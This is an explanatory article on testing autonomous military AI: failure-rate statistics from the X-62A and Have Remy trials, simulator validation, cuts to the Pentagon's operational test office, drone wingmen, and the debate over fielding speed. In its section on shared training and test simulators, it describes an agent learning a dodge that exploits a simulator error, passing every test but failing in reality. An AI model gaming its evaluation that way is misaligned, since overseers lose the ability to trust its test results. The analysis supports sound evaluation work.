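The X-62A made 21 test flights in DARPA's dogfighting program, and the later missile-dodging project, Have Remy, covered more than 100 test points. Even if no agent lost control or broke a safety limit, the flights would rule out only failure rates above 13 percent, and the test points only those above 3 percent.

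Those limits may be good enough for an experiment with two pilots aboard, but they are far too high for a large fleet. A thousand drones flying ten missions each would have 300 failures at a rate of 3 percent, and one at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 1,800 flights at Have Remy's pace of roughly 17 test points per flight. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

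### Why even these limits are too optimistic

The formula is valid only if every trial tests the same system. During the X-62A's 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. If the final version flew only the last five flights, those flights alone support a limit of 45 percent. If it flew only once, the limit is 95 percent. The earlier flights are still useful, since most of the code carried over and the engineers were fixing known problems. But a correction can introduce a new fault, and no formula can determine how much the earlier flights should count when assessing the new version.

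Test points in the same flight are not independent either. They share the weather, the crew, the aircraft's condition and any sensor that was slightly off that day. A common approximation converts n test points, flown m to a flight, into a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ measures how similar the results within a flight are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.2, 100 test points in six flights are equivalent to 24 independent trials, and the limit is about 12 percent. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only six trials, and the limit is 39 percent. In Have Remy, the test points were also divided among at least five agents, so each flew about 20 on average. For one agent with 20 clean, independent points, the limit would be 14 percent.

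The limit also applies only to the mix of situations that the testers chose, and in war the enemy chooses many of the situations. Thousands of ordinary games would not have revealed KataGo's weakness to the ring, so testers also need people or programs that search for ways to make the weapon fail.

### Simulated trials and simulator validation

A simulator can run the missing 30,000 trials overnight, using the same software each time and as many enemy missiles as the testers want.

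Before using a simulator as evidence, the Pentagon puts it through three steps. Verification checks that the software computes what its designers intended. Validation checks how closely its results match the real world for a particular purpose. Accreditation is the official decision that the match is good enough for that purpose, and it covers only that purpose. Testers might accredit a simulator for measuring how tightly a jet turns but reject it for predicting when an infrared sensor loses a target.

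Building a simulator to test weapons can be slow and difficult. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026) describes the Joint Simulation Environment, which the Pentagon built to test the F-35 fighter in combat scenarios that were too expensive or dangerous to fly on a range. The developers underestimated the work, abandoned the first design and started again. The second attempt succeeded, and Schmidt and Guertin consider it the gold standard for such simulators. But by the time it was ready, manufacturers had built more than 1,000 F-35s, so the faults found in the final tests cost more to correct.

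Even an accredited simulator leaves an error that extra runs cannot remove. Let δ be the largest amount by which the real failure rate could exceed the simulated one. After N clean simulated trials, the limit on the real rate is roughly

$$p_{\text{real}} \le \frac{3}{N} + \delta$$

With 30,000 runs, the first term is 0.01 percent. If δ could be as high as 5 percent, the simulation supports a limit of about 5 percent. A million more runs would not improve that limit, because only evidence from the real system can reduce δ.

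Test flights can lower the upper limit on the failure rate faster than the table suggests, because they produce measurements as well as passes and failures. Suppose an agent must stay at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft, and in 30,000 simulated fights it never comes closer than 1,200. In 21 real flights, the closest distance differs from the simulator's prediction by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 50 feet. Breaking the rule would take an error of more than 200 feet, or four standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that happens about three times in 100,000. An estimate from only 21 flights is uncertain, so the true standard deviation could be 68 feet. That would raise the chance to about 1 in 600, still far below the 13 percent limit from counting passes and failures alone.

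The assumption about the distribution of errors is the weak point. Testers can learn the size of ordinary errors from twenty-one flights, but very little about rare, large ones, which may have causes that never occurred in the tests, such as a failed sensor. Schmidt and Guertin warn that small modeling errors can produce "rosy outcomes" that collapse under combat stress.

### When training and testing share a simulator

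Testing a policy in the simulator that trained it is circular. If the simulated missile turns more slowly than the real one, an agent can learn a dodge that would fail against the real one and still pass 30,000 tests in that simulator.

If there is a 10 percent chance that the simulator contains an error the agent has learned to exploit, a perfect score in that simulator does not change that chance, because the agent would pass with or without the error.

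A separate test simulator helps if its builders make different mistakes from those in the training simulator. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the training simulator contains a hidden error, and that the test simulator would expose the error unless it shared it. If the chance of sharing it is 50 percent, a clean test result lowers the chance of a hidden error to about 5 percent. If the chance of sharing it is only 10 percent, the figure falls to about 1 percent. Two teams can easily write different code for an aircraft's motion, but independent information about an enemy missile is much harder to get, since both teams may have to use the same intelligence estimate.

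Engineers can also write down the simulator's predictions before each flight. Only new flights test the simulator, because one adjusted to match earlier flights will fit those flights well. Engineers might predict 20 measurements, such as roll rate and closest distance, each with a range that should contain the real value 95 percent of the time. About one measurement should fall outside its range by chance. If six do, the simulator is wrong or its ranges are too narrow. This works for the aircraft but not for simulated missiles like Have Remy's.

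Testing can continue after troops receive the weapon. The directive requires monitoring for changes in the environment, the input data or the way people use the system. If a fault occurs on average once in 1,000 missions, a fleet that flies 1,000 missions a month has a 95 percent chance of encountering it within three months. But the fault's first appearance may be a real attack on the wrong target. Monitoring in peacetime also records few enemy tricks.

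### A smaller test office and an order to move faster

Someone outside the weapon's program needs to check the test simulator, because the program's managers have a budget and a deadline to protect. In the Pentagon, much of that work belongs to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees testing of major weapons and reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he argued that some of the office's functions were redundant and did not help troops get the best systems quickly. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilian and 12 military staff before the order, which allowed it 30 civilian and 15 military staff. Senator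 Warren's office (2026) cites a news report that the test office's budget would fall by 80 percent.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, counts authorized civilian positions, and its figures show a partial recovery.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authorized civilian positions | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Positions in air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |

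The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. GAO asked whether the office needs explicit requirements to oversee classified programs and those on a faster acquisition track, since its clearest legal duties concern the largest programs.

In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). It requires the department to eliminate "blockers" to rapid fielding in areas including "test and evaluation and certification." A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in law. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law, though the strategy does not identify it as a requirement to waive.

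One of the strategy's seven flagship projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation. The strategy promises "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops", which presumably means that simulators will inform development and military operations, and that results from both will improve the simulators. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) says the project is for simulation and testing, but the strategy and the department's digital and AI office (CDAO) mention only simulation.

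The project could narrow the sim-to-real gap if it uses results from real operations to correct the simulators. But if it supplies one shared simulator for both training and testing, it could make the circularity worse. It is unclear from the public descriptions which it will do, or who will validate its models.

NSPM-11 supports testing more strongly than the January strategy does. Both call for faster adoption, but NSPM-11 also calls for "rigorous" testing, a plan for an AI test range, and standard methods for testing AI in national security, due for review within 120 days.

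Deadlines are adding to the pressure. The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programs, and wants it operating by October 1, 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists milestones for robotics careers, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but none for testing.

### The drone wingmen

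The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026, Anduril and General Atomics won contracts to build the first ones, and six other companies will compete to develop the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). By September, Anduril's jet had flown beside F-35s (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*), but the company was still working toward demonstrating real teamwork between the drone and a crewed fighter.

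No public account appears to specify which of the drones' functions engineers programmed by hand and which a network learned in a simulator. The difference matters for testing. Conventional software can handle taking off, following a route and holding a position beside another jet, and engineers can check it against written requirements one by one. Learned tactics have no such requirements, so testers have to rely much more on statistics from many trials. A flight next to an F-35 is good evidence that the drone can fly safely near one, but little evidence of how well it would fight.

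Separating the aircraft from the software lets the Air Force replace a weak supplier or adopt a better program quickly, but it also multiplies the testing. If all six companies' software flew on both aircraft, there would be 12 combinations. Testing each at 100 points without a failure would take 1,200 points and still leave an upper limit of 3 percent on each combination's failure rate. Results from one combination would only partly carry over to another, as Sun and Tan's duels in different fighters showed.

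If an F-35 pilot designates a group of enemy aircraft, the drones are semi-autonomous and don't need the directive's senior review. If the drones can also choose targets themselves, they need the review, and a later version with a substantially different algorithm or different targets may need another review. The rules on realistic testing apply in both cases.

### Is slow testing or untested autonomy the greater danger?

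Hegseth's strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Its supporters can point to the war in Ukraine, where jammers and tactics change within weeks. A drone that spends a year in testing may arrive with a radio the enemy already knows how to block.

An example with invented numbers shows how delaying an update can reduce the number of successful missions. Suppose new jamming has cut a drone's success rate to 40 percent, and a software update would raise it to 60 percent but needs three months of testing. At 1,000 missions a month, waiting means 600 fewer successes. If the forces instead install the update at once, and a fault makes every mission fail until engineers fix it a month later, they lose 400 successes in the first month and gain 200 in each of the next two, so they break even. In this example, installing the update immediately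 does at least as well as waiting, however likely the fault is.

Later successes can make up for a fault that makes drones miss, but not for one that makes them attack friendly troops or civilians. A month is a long time to leave that second kind of fault in place. The argument for speed is therefore convincing for a jamming update on a cheap drone whose operator picks the targets, but much weaker for software that decides what to attack.

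Officials also argue that AI has already proved itself in combat, but success with software that helps people process data is weak evidence about weapons that learned to fight in a simulator. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House committee in May that the question is no longer whether AI works but how to extend it to more than three million users. With that many users, he was probably describing software for staff and analysts. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, finds that the military's current systems mostly help people process data, and that autonomous drones still need a good deal of help from their pilots.

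Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, that shrinking the Pentagon's test office could speed up fielding but risked removing independent oversight. Schmidt and Guertin, who once ran the office, argue that the gap between fielding and testing is already growing. They are obviously attached to the office, but they cite a 2024 study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, that reached the same conclusion. They report that troops have received drones that could not connect to a Navy ship and an AI guidance system that failed under jamming.

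Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, argues that deep cuts to testing could slow the adoption of AI systems, because soldiers have to trust a system before they will use it widely. He wants the Pentagon to modernize testing and invest in better test environments and in red-teaming, where a friendly team plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail.

Schmidt and Guertin also want faster testing. They propose counting good evidence from developmental tests toward operational testing, so that troops do not have to repeat the same tests, and having people design tests that computers run in large numbers. But they consider the automated tools too immature to replace experienced testers, and the Pentagon has already cut its testing staff.
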